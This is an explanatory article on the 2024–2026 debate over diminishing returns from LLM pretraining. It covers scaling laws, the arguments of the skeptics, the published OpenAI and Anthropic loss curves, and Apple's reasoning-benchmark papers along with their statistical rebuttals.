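# Scaling skeptics and the 2024–2025 debate over diminishing returns from LLM pretraining

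## What the scaling skeptics claimed and what "diminishing returns" means

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict text. For several years developers improved these models mainly by scaling them up, using more adjustable parameters, more training text and more compute, the total calculation used to train or run a model. Scaling skeptics hold that this alone will not produce general intelligence, the ability to do most of the intellectual work that people do. In November 2024, press reports of disappointing new models and remarks by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever brought their long-running dispute with AI companies to a wide public. The best-known skeptic, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, took those reports as confirmation and claimed vindication again after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

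Much of the argument depended on what "diminishing returns" meant. The phrase has an exact meaning in scaling research and several looser ones elsewhere.

### Training a language model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network starts with random settings and reads a passage of text. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program checks how much probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, then adjusts the network slightly to make that token more likely. Repeating this over a very large body of text produces a base model. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the procedure step by step. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most other techniques in modern AI make use of the intelligence that comes from pretraining.

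Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the score that pretraining is meant to lower. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After the model reads "I really like", it assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The pretraining loss is the average across all the predicted tokens. If the model gave "really" a probability of 0.1, "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.2, the negative logs would be 2.30, 0.69 and 1.61, for an average of 1.54. A loss of zero would require certainty about every token, which real text does not allow. The loss also depends on the test text and on how the developer splits text into tokens, so losses from different companies' models are hard to compare.

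Post-training is everything developers do to a base model after pretraining. They fine-tune it on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. According to Raschka, pretraining supplies knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. Reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's o1, previewed in the autumn of 2024, made the approach widely known. Microsoft AI (2026) built MAI-Thinking-1 in the same two stages, pretraining and post-training, with a reinforcement learning phase of many thousands of steps. Pretraining loss doesn't measure any of this, which is why the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), says the metric leaves out at least half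 of what matters.

### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts pretraining loss from model size, data and compute. The best-known early one comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Working mostly at OpenAI, they trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. When they divided the compute sensibly between model size and data, loss followed a power law:

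L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the compute and C₀ is a constant that depends on details such as the tokenizer. C₀ cancels out when we compare losses at different amounts of compute. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is a cut of about 11 percent. A hundred times the compute cuts it by about 21 percent. Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times the compute.

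If a model has a loss of 3.00, ten times the compute lowers it to 2.67, a hundred times to 2.38, and a thousand times to 2.12. Each tenfold increase cuts the loss by about 11 percent, but the absolute drop shrinks (0.33, then 0.29, then 0.26). These are diminishing returns in the strict sense, and they were part of the scaling law from the start. Kaplan and colleagues wrote in their discussion that "there are diminishing returns with increasing scale". The pseudonymous writer gwern, an early believer in scaling, made the same point in November 2024 in a comment on Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns* (2024), saying that researchers had always known about and measured the severe diminishing returns, and had used those power laws to forecast and design the models. A new model that uses ten times the compute of the last one and has an 11 percent lower loss is exactly on trend, even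 if the improvement feels disappointing.

The 2020 paper also gives two reasons why the curve must eventually bend. People do not write with perfect predictability, so loss has to level off somewhere above zero. The paper's equations also conflict at large enough scale. Its recipe puts most extra compute into larger models, so the amount of text grows slowly, roughly as C^0.26, where C is compute. A separate law linking loss to the amount of text then lets loss fall only as about C^−0.03, while the compute law has it falling faster, as C^−0.05. Eventually the compute law predicts a lower loss than the text can support. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that this would happen near a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7. They called those numbers highly uncertain, and conjectured that 1.7 might be roughly the unpredictability of language itself.

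They left a further question open, which was whether continued improvement in loss would carry over to the tasks people care about.

### Four claims under one name

"Scaling is hitting a wall" can mean at least four things:

1. Pretraining loss has stopped falling as the scaling law predicts.
2. The inputs to scaling are running out, above all text written by people.
3. Lower loss no longer buys useful ability.
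4. Scaling language models cannot reach general intelligence, whatever the loss does.

These claims require different evidence. Only loss figures at known amounts of compute can show whether the scaling law still holds, and the leading companies were not publishing them in 2024. Assessing a shortage of text requires counting the available tokens and looking for substitutes. Determining whether lower loss improves ability requires good tests of ability. The claim about general intelligence is the hardest to test, because a skeptic can accept every point on the loss curve and still hold it.

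Writers on both sides moved between these claims without saying so. When an interviewer for Communications of the ACM remarked in 2025 that several people now saw diminishing returns in LLMs, Marcus replied that he had coined the phrase in an essay about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He thereby treated a slowdown and a ceiling as one prediction. The scaling hypothesis, which believers defended, also had more than one definition. Garrison Lovely, in The Obsolete Newsletter, defined it in November 2024 as the idea that more data, training time and parameters will improve performance. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), Marcus defined it as the idea that adding data and chips would be enough to reach AGI. Evidence that scaling improves performance supports Lovely's version but does not show whether scaling is enough to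 reach AGI.

### The skeptics before November 2024

Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, had been saying for years that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, was not enough. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) he wrote that it "may well be approaching a wall". His most quoted statement is *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay in the magazine Nautilus. Its main objection is that the scaling laws measure how well a model predicts words, which is not the same as comprehension. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-3 was given a story about a person who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and it continued the story by having the person drink the mixture and die. Marcus also called the laws "mere observations" that might not hold forever, as Moore's law in computer chips had not, though he did not say that loss had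 already departed from them. He suspected that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns", citing work at DeepMind and Google in which models larger than GPT-3 became more fluent without becoming more truthful or better at reasoning.

Marcus's alternative was neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs. A rule such as x = y + 2 works for any value of y, including untried ones. Marcus thought neural networks were good at filling in between familiar examples but poor with novelty. He pointed to a 2021 contest in the computer game NetHack, which generates a new dungeon for every game. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entry by a score of three to one. He also saw DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo as support for his view, since it combined neural networks with tree search, an old symbolic technique.

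In April 2024 Marcus argued directly that progress was slowing, in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*. He plotted scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and saw huge jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, then very little from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo thirteen months later. He conceded that a test with a maximum of 100 percent leaves little room for improvement near the top. So he added the word-grouping puzzle Connections, where models were still far below good human players, and found the same pattern of a big leap followed by a modest one. Both comparisons track test scores by model and don't include loss or compute, so they bear on what users were getting from new models rather than on the scaling law.

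Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was among those who ridiculed the 2022 essay, writing that AI was not hitting a wall and that cars with AI driving assistance weren't either. Yet he too rejected the idea that language models would lead to human-level intelligence, and called them an "off-ramp". He argued that text captures too little of the world, so a system that only predicts words has no adequate model of physical reality and cannot plan in it. He proposed another kind of deep learning, in which networks learn abstract predictions from video and other sensory data. His proposal did not use symbols, and by Marcus's account he had joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the other two leading pioneers of deep learning, in calling for symbol manipulation to be replaced outright.

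François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that people were measuring the wrong thing. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, which Tommy He, in *tufazip* (2026), describes as how effectively a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new abilities. By this standard, a model that answers more questions because it has read more text has gained skill but may have gained no intelligence. Chollet built ARC, a set of grid puzzles in which the solver must work out an unfamiliar rule from a handful of examples. His objection concerns the claim about general intelligence, so a falling loss curve does not answer it.

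Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University made a narrower argument about planning. He and his students gave language models block-stacking problems and found that performance fell sharply when they disguised the names of the objects and actions, even though the logic stayed the same. Kambhampati concluded that the models were retrieving something like remembered plans. He proposed still using them to suggest plans, but having separate, reliable programs check each one.

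The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor came closest to covering the whole list in "AI scaling myths", published in June 2024 with the subtitle "Scaling will run out. The question is when." They accepted that loss had fallen with great regularity, but argued that users want new abilities and that no law governs when those appear. They also argued that if models mostly learn tasks already contained in their training text, more text stops helping once it covers all such tasks. They estimated that transcribing all of YouTube would yield less than the 15 trillion tokens that Meta had already used for Llama 3. They thought it meaningless to ask when text would "run out", since more can always be had at a rising price. They suggested that scaling could end as a business decision, much as chip makers stopped competing on clock speed. They allowed that a couple of orders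 of magnitude of scaling might remain, or none, and saw virtually no chance that scaling alone would produce AGI.

The skeptics largely agreed about general intelligence but about little else. Marcus expected help from symbolic methods and LeCun from a different kind of neural network, while Narayanan and Kapoor backed no particular successor. None of them had shown that loss was departing from the scaling law.

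### The case for scaling

In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, summed up the believers' view in a slogan: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel laid out the argument for it in *Will scaling work?* (2023), a debate between two invented characters, Believer and Skeptic.

Believer starts with the past results of scaling. Loss had followed its curve through million-fold increases in compute, and OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from models that used as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute. Scores on broad tests had risen with compute. GPT-4 had also overcome failings that critics had earlier called limits of neural networks. Believer asks why a hard ceiling would sit exactly between mediocre and advanced reasoning, when the models had already picked up common sense and some abstraction.

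The next step is a reply to the objection that predicting words is a shallow goal. To continue a passage from a physics textbook well, a model must capture the physics behind it. Training on code makes models better at reasoning in ordinary language, which suggests that they learn some structure common to both. On this view, loss indirectly measures understanding.

A small drop in loss can also come with a large gain in ability. Patel estimates that scale increased about a hundredfold from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Under the 2020 formula, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers loss by only about a fifth, yet Marcus himself calls GPT-4 "vastly better" than GPT-3. Kaplan and colleagues had suggested why this might happen. If part of the loss is unavoidable noise, the loss above that floor is what matters. With a floor of 1.7, a fall from 2.0 to 1.9 cuts total loss by 5 percent but reducible loss by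 a third. Believer adds that the world could pay for another ten-thousandfold increase over GPT-4 with less than one percent of its yearly output, before counting better algorithms and chips.

Patel gives Skeptic a strong version of the objection that there is too little text to keep scaling. Under the rule of thumb that developers had adopted since 2020, extra compute should go about equally into larger models and more text, so ten times the compute requires roughly three times the text. Skeptic estimates that training a model able to write a scientific paper would take 10^35 operations and about 100,000 times more text than seemed to exist. Believer replies that models can make their own training material. If a base model solves a hard problem once in a hundred tries, reinforcement learning can reward that success and raise the rate to ten in a hundred, then to ninety. Skeptic answers that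 nobody had yet shown that reinforcement learning adds to a model's underlying abilities rather than bringing out what was already there.

Patel gave a 70 percent chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would reach AGI by 2040, and a 30 percent chance that the skeptics were right. He thought that if training models on their own output failed, they would never get near the floor of the loss curve.

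## Insiders' reports of a slowdown in 2024 and the loss figures published in 2026

### The press reports of November 2024

On November 9, 2024, the technology news site The Information published a story headlined "OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows". It reported that ChatGPT use was growing while the models underneath it seemed to be improving more slowly. The main evidence was Orion, the model OpenAI was preparing to follow GPT-4. Unnamed employees who had used or tested Orion said it improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some researchers at the company, also unnamed, thought Orion handled language better but was no more reliable at other tasks, such as coding.

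The same story also cited a person who had heard Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tell staff that Orion already matched GPT-4 with only a fifth of its training complete. That suggests the model was on track, although loss always falls more slowly late in a training run than early on. The reporters linked the slowdown to a shortage of good new text. They wrote that OpenAI had set up a team to work on the shortage and had trained Orion partly on text written by its other models. They also reported that Google was making changes after similar difficulties.

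Reuters published its own report two days later. Three anonymous sources told its reporters that the major AI companies were facing delays and disappointing results as they tried to beat GPT-4. Ilya Sutskever, speaking on the record, said that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued, in the reporters' paraphrase. In the remarks they quoted directly, he called the 2010s "the age of scaling" and said that everyone was now looking for the next thing. His view carried weight because few people had done more to promote scaling. But he had left OpenAI that May, before Orion was finished, and had founded Safe Superintelligence, which was looking for an alternative.

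On November 13 Bloomberg reported similar problems at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Two people familiar with Orion said it had fallen short of OpenAI's hopes, and that in late summer it still did poorly on coding questions unlike those in its training data. Three people said Google's next Gemini model was not meeting internal expectations. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was behind schedule. It beat the previous Opus in tests, but by less than the company had expected given its size and cost. Bloomberg's sources were also anonymous, and some may have been the same people who had talked to The Information, so the two accounts of Orion may not be independent.

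All three stories left open what exactly had slowed. The sources complained about coding, test scores and cost, and nobody gave a loss figure.

Altman replied on November 14 by posting "there is no wall". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a podcast interview released on November 11 that scaling would probably continue, but granted that nobody could explain in theory why it worked. He also said Anthropic still planned to release Claude 3.5 Opus, which it never did. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used for training, told investors on November 20 that pretraining was still scaling. He called this an empirical law rather than a physical one, and added that scaling pretraining was no longer enough by itself. All three had a financial stake in whether scaling continued, and they offered no more data than the anonymous sources had.

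### Sutskever's argument about data

Sutskever gave the reasoning behind the Reuters remark on December 13, 2024, at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The occasion was an award for a 2014 paper on translating sentences with neural networks, which Sutskever had written with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. The argument was short:

1. Pretraining improves when developers add both compute and data.
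2. Compute keeps growing, through better chips, better algorithms and larger clusters of machines.
3. Data does not keep growing, because there is only one internet. Sutskever called data "the fossil fuel of AI" and said that the field had reached peak data.
4. Therefore pretraining "as we know it will unquestionably end".

Sutskever then listed what might come next: agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves), synthetic data, and using more compute while a model answers. He used a slide on biology to show that a scaling trend can change. In most mammals, brain mass rises with body mass along one line, but human ancestors follow a steeper one.

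Sutskever was not a skeptic about AI in general. Later in the talk, he predicted superintelligence, meaning systems that would reason, learn from little data, act on their own and perhaps be self-aware. He shared Marcus's view that pretraining was reaching its limits, but they disagreed about nearly everything that would follow.

The third step is the weak one, because developers can still learn to get more from human text even though the amount may be nearly fixed. Patel and Han (2026) measured this improvement in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one open recipe for building a model and one public collection of text. They then trained models on different combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, compared with 3.7 for better models. The collections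 had improved because their makers gathered text more widely and filtered it better.

Their training runs used at most 10^19 operations, roughly a millionth of what a leading model takes. The experiment supports the idea that text selection matters a great deal, but because runs that small need only a tiny fraction of the available text, it cannot show what happens once a developer has used up all the good text.

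### Orion becomes GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion on February 27, 2025, under the name GPT-4.5. Two weeks earlier, Altman had announced that it would be the company's last model without a chain of thought. At the release, he warned that it would not crush benchmarks. Developers paid 30 times as much for input text as they did with GPT-4o, and 15 times as much for output. OpenAI withdrew the model from its developer service that July.

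Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had early access to GPT-4.5, estimated that it had taken about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4. He found everything a little better, in ways that were hard to point to. This matches the account The Information's sources had given in November of an improvement that was smaller than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and not worth its price to most users.

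In a discussion that OpenAI published in April 2025, however, the people who built GPT-4.5 treated pretraining as a form of compression and relied on loss more than on benchmarks. According to a summary by Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs, they held that even a small improvement in loss can greatly change a model's behavior. The test text they trusted most was OpenAI's own private code, because a model could not have seen it on the internet. They considered GPT-4.5 a success by that measure but did not publish the loss figure.

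### Two verdicts in November 2025

A year after the first reports, two of the three people who wrote the 2014 paper publicly took opposite sides on scaling. Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025. Vinyals, by then a research leader at Google DeepMind, attributed its gains to better pretraining and better post-training. He wrote that, contrary to "the popular belief that scaling is over", the improvement from Gemini 2.5 was as large as any the team had seen, with "no walls in sight".

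A week later Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that 2020 to 2025 had been the age of scaling and that the field was now returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". Sutskever said another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. The more fundamental problem, he said, was that models generalize far worse than people do, scoring well on hard tests and then making elementary mistakes in ordinary use. He still expected a system that learns as well as a human, and then surpasses humans, within 5 to 20 years.

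These two statements conflict less than they seem to, because one is about the latest model and the other is about how far the method can go. Vinyals had seen Google's internal results and Sutskever had not, but Google published no loss figures, so outsiders had to take his claim on trust.

### OpenAI's loss record

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published a chart of the loss of 13 base models on one fixed set of its own code, which it had kept out of training. The chart bears directly on the 2024 debate, but OpenAI published it for an unrelated reason. Pachocki wrote that the company had hesitated because the figures would help competitors, and had published them to give AI developers a common measure for safety limits. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives many of the exact values.

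| OpenAI model | Year | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 |
| Unreleased internal model | 2026 | 0.732 |

Undoing the logarithm turns a loss back into a probability. GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 37 percent. GPT-4o and o3 reached about 40 or 41 percent, and GPT-6.2 Astra about 47 percent.

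METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) places the change in slope in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The fit excludes the internal model. The ratio depends on how the lines are drawn, and METR gives a range of about four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

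The slow first line averages two different periods. Loss dropped by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then hardly changed. Mowshowitz sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. The exception is GPT-4.5, whose loss was so low that GPT-5.5 only about equaled it. Steady improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

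The slowdown that insiders described in 2024 was real. The base models in OpenAI's products had stopped getting much better at predicting text, and this continued for about a year after the insiders spoke. Raschka reads the same chart as proof of the view he already held in 2025, that pretraining was not plateauing. That view is clearly right for 2026, but the chart supports Sutskever on OpenAI's main models in 2024 and 2025.

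But a plateau over time doesn't mean the scaling law has failed. The law relates loss to compute, and OpenAI plotted loss against dates. If a company trains base models of about the same scale for three years, its loss will stay about the same even if the law holds. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute, which could show whether the law has failed.

GPT-4.5 allows a rough check because it is the one model from the flat years that OpenAI clearly made much larger. Its loss fell, so scaling up still worked. If Karpathy's tenfold estimate is right, loss should have fallen from 0.91 to about 0.81 under the 2020 formula, but GPT-4.5 reached only 0.876. That shortfall fits the reports of disappointment inside OpenAI. It is weak evidence against the formula, though, because Kaplan and colleagues fitted it to web text rather than private code, and the slope differs between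 kinds of text.

### Why loss fell faster in 2026

The pseudonymous writer gw (2026) offers the simplest explanation in *gw's Shortform*. gw argues that OpenAI was widely known to have tried and failed for two years to scale up pretraining. A model code-named Spud followed around March 2026, close to METR's bend. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its training problems, applied two years of accumulated improvements, and used computing capacity it had been unable to exploit before. Outsiders usually estimate that a very large training run takes three or four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra left time for further scale-ups. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and faults METR for leaving it out.

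If gw is right, the plateau was a problem at one company, and the fast fall afterwards was partly that company catching up. A straight line from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra would fall by about 0.04 a year. Because a company can release a backlog only once, the rate of 0.156 would then be a poor guide to 2027.

Another possibility is that AI systems had begun to speed up the research itself. The timing fits, since AI agents took on a growing share of work at the leading companies during 2026. Mowshowitz sees the record as further evidence that progress is accelerating and will probably keep accelerating. The loss figures alone aren't enough to distinguish this explanation from gw's, because either would produce a steep fall in 2026. Later figures could help, since the effect of catching up should fade while a speed-up from AI research should continue.

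The bend could also be partly an artifact of measurement, a worry the philosopher Toby Ord raised soon after the chart appeared. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out. OpenAI concedes that its test set is small, and the set contains only code. Putting more code into the training mix will lower the loss on this set without improving the model equally on other text, and Raschka lists the share of code among the ordinary choices that may produce gains.

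OpenAI also switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the chart corrects for this. With a larger vocabulary, each token tends to cover more text and is harder to predict, so an uncorrected chart would understate the improvement between those two models and might make the plateau look a little flatter than it is. The switch cannot explain the drop in loss in 2026, which came long afterwards.

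### Anthropic's curve

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve on December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). This made it possible to compare two companies. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the curves are comparable, because the companies use different test data and units.

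Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus had 0.295 a year later. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had reached 0.250. Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, has a loss of 0.237, and an internal model from November 2026 has 0.225.

Anthropic's curve therefore also has a flat stretch, much shorter than OpenAI's, which covers the months when the press reports appeared. Loss fell by about 11 percent from Claude 1 to the first of those Sonnets, then by another 10 percent from the last of them to Mythos Preview. In an update that Techkoll describes, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in the years before.

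Anthropic measured on its own data, so a quirk in OpenAI's code set cannot account for the general decline. The long plateau looks specific to OpenAI, as gw's account would predict. If AI-assisted research were the main cause of the sharp bend, a similar bend should have appeared at Anthropic, whose researchers also had strong models to help them. The steepening there was milder, so AI-assisted research may still have contributed.

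Kaplan points out that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved capabilities while barely changing loss, so GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss in the table above despite very different abilities.

Anthropic's disclosures about compute also complicate any claim of victory for scaling. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 operations each, and often with far less. That limit is about five times the 2 × 10^25 operations that the research group Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, released in 2023. According to 机器之心, Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms, which has contributed more to recent gains than the size of training runs has. Pretraining kept improving after 2024, but at Anthropic much of the improvement came from the kind of research that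 Sutskever had said the field would need.

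## Apple's experiments on reasoning and the rebuttals to them

Skeptics objected that predicting text is not reasoning, and loss figures cannot settle that objection. For evidence about reasoning, they relied heavily on two papers from a group of researchers at Apple, published in October 2024 and June 2025. In both, the researchers tested finished models on problems with known answers. The results are relevant to the claim about general intelligence, but they cannot show that the gains from more pretraining were shrinking, because the researchers did not measure those gains.

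### School maths problems with changed numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems, into templates. They did this because GSM8K is public, so models may have been trained on its questions and answers. In one question, a child has 62 toys, of which 31 are building blocks, 8 are stuffed animals, 9 are stacking rings and the rest are bouncy balls, and the solver must find the number of bouncy balls (14). The template replaces the names and numbers with variables and adds conditions that keep the problem solvable. The researchers generated 50 versions from each template, making 50 test sets of 100 questions.

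Apple's researchers tested 25 models. Most were small open models from Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Meta, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and four came from OpenAI. The researchers also made harder versions of the problems by adding clauses. In one problem, the model has to work out the price of a 60-minute phone call when the rate drops after 10 minutes. The hardest version adds a second drop after 25 minutes and a discount on bills over $10. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

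| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 | 4.0 | 10.1 |

The last column comes from the test that drew the most attention. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted five and answered 185. Putting eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt, all without the distracting clause, helped some weaker models but did not restore the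 accuracy of the stronger ones.

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were probably matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning formally. They came closest to a claim about scaling in an appendix, where they suggested that more training data would not improve reasoning. As evidence, they fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 problems with one added clause. The model got slightly better at those and worse at problems with two added clauses. Fine-tuning one small model on a narrow set of problems is weak evidence about pretraining.

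### How much of the drop was chance

*GSM-Symbolic* emphasized how much scores varied across the 50 test sets. The gap between the best and worst scores was more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 points for Phi-3.5-mini. Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov replied in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) that variation of this kind would be expected from chance alone.

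They treat each answer as a weighted coin flip. If a model answers correctly with probability p, its score on n questions has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.8 and n = 100, this is √(0.16/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The best and worst of 50 such scores typically lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart, or 18 points. The real figure should be somewhat lower, because a model gets some questions right every time and others wrong every time, and those add no randomness. Gaps of 12 and 15 points are therefore unsurprising. The formula also explains why scores varied more on the harder versions, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had taken as a sign of pattern matching. As accuracy falls from near 100 percent toward 50, p(1 − p) grows.

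Each original score rests on only 100 questions, so some of the declines on the new questions could be due to chance. Phi-3.5-mini fell by 5.9 points from 88 percent, but that original score has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the fall is less than two standard errors. Ivanova and colleagues found that only 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new questions, while one did significantly better. Even these counts are unreliable, because two of the four significant results involve the base versions of Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. Apple's results give each of these the same average on the new questions as its instruction-tuned version, which looks like a copying error. Pooling the model families gave weak evidence of a general decline.

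Some decline was also predictable because the sums had become harder. The toy template draws the total from between 100 and 500, whereas the original total was 62. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often Phi-3.5-mini made mistakes in plain addition and estimated that the larger numbers in this template would lower its score by 4.5 points even if it set up every sum correctly.

Mirzadeh and colleagues responded in a later version of their paper. They accepted that the results were not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they rejected those assumptions. In their view, someone who truly understands a grade-school problem solves it practically every time, so answers should not be modeled as coin flips. They pointed to a test in which they had changed only the names in the questions, and Gemma 2 9B failed some that it had answered correctly with the original names. This is good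 evidence that the model was unreliable, but it is evidence against reasoning only under a strict definition in which a reasoner hardly ever makes mistakes.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models and accounted for some templates being harder than others. Eight models showed a significant change, but in four of them the effect was no longer significant after correcting for the larger numbers. In only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the researchers found no explanation except reliance on patterns learned in training. All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the leading systems, though GPT-4o lost only a tenth of a point in Apple's own test.

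The irrelevant-clause result held up much better. Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did worse with the clauses added, by margins far too large for chance. It is still unclear whether the clauses were really irrelevant. Apple did not release these questions, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a replication on the forum LessWrong, used 945 new ones with clauses written by Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 all scored lower with the clauses added. But GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the clauses as truly irrelevant. On those questions, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

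GPT-4o was one of the models Apple tested, so ambiguous wording probably explains part of its drop in 2024 too. It can't explain all the errors Apple published, because a small kiwi is clearly still a kiwi. The filter may also have removed the clauses most likely to confuse a language model, since a language model did the filtering. But a second model kept about three times as many clauses, and the drop disappeared on that larger set as well.

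### Puzzles of increasing size

OpenAI's o1-preview had coped with the added clauses better than any other model, which suggested that reasoning models might be escaping these problems. In the second Apple paper, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested such models on four puzzles that they could enlarge step by step without changing the rules:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves.
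- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers stand in a row with one empty space, and the two colors must change places. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks, as in Kambhampati's planning tests.

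The researchers mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Each pair shares a base model, so the comparison holds pretraining fixed and isolates the effect of reasoning. The researchers allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer, collected 25 answers for each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator.

Apple's researchers found that results differed across three ranges of difficulty. On small puzzles, standard models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used far fewer tokens. The reasoning models often found a correct solution to these early, then kept exploring wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, though somewhat later for the reasoning models. In the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at around eight disks.

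The reasoning models also generated more text as the puzzles grew, until they neared the size where accuracy collapsed. They then began to generate less, even though most were well below the token limit. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues called this a scaling limit, referring to the compute a model uses while answering, which is separate from the compute used in pretraining.

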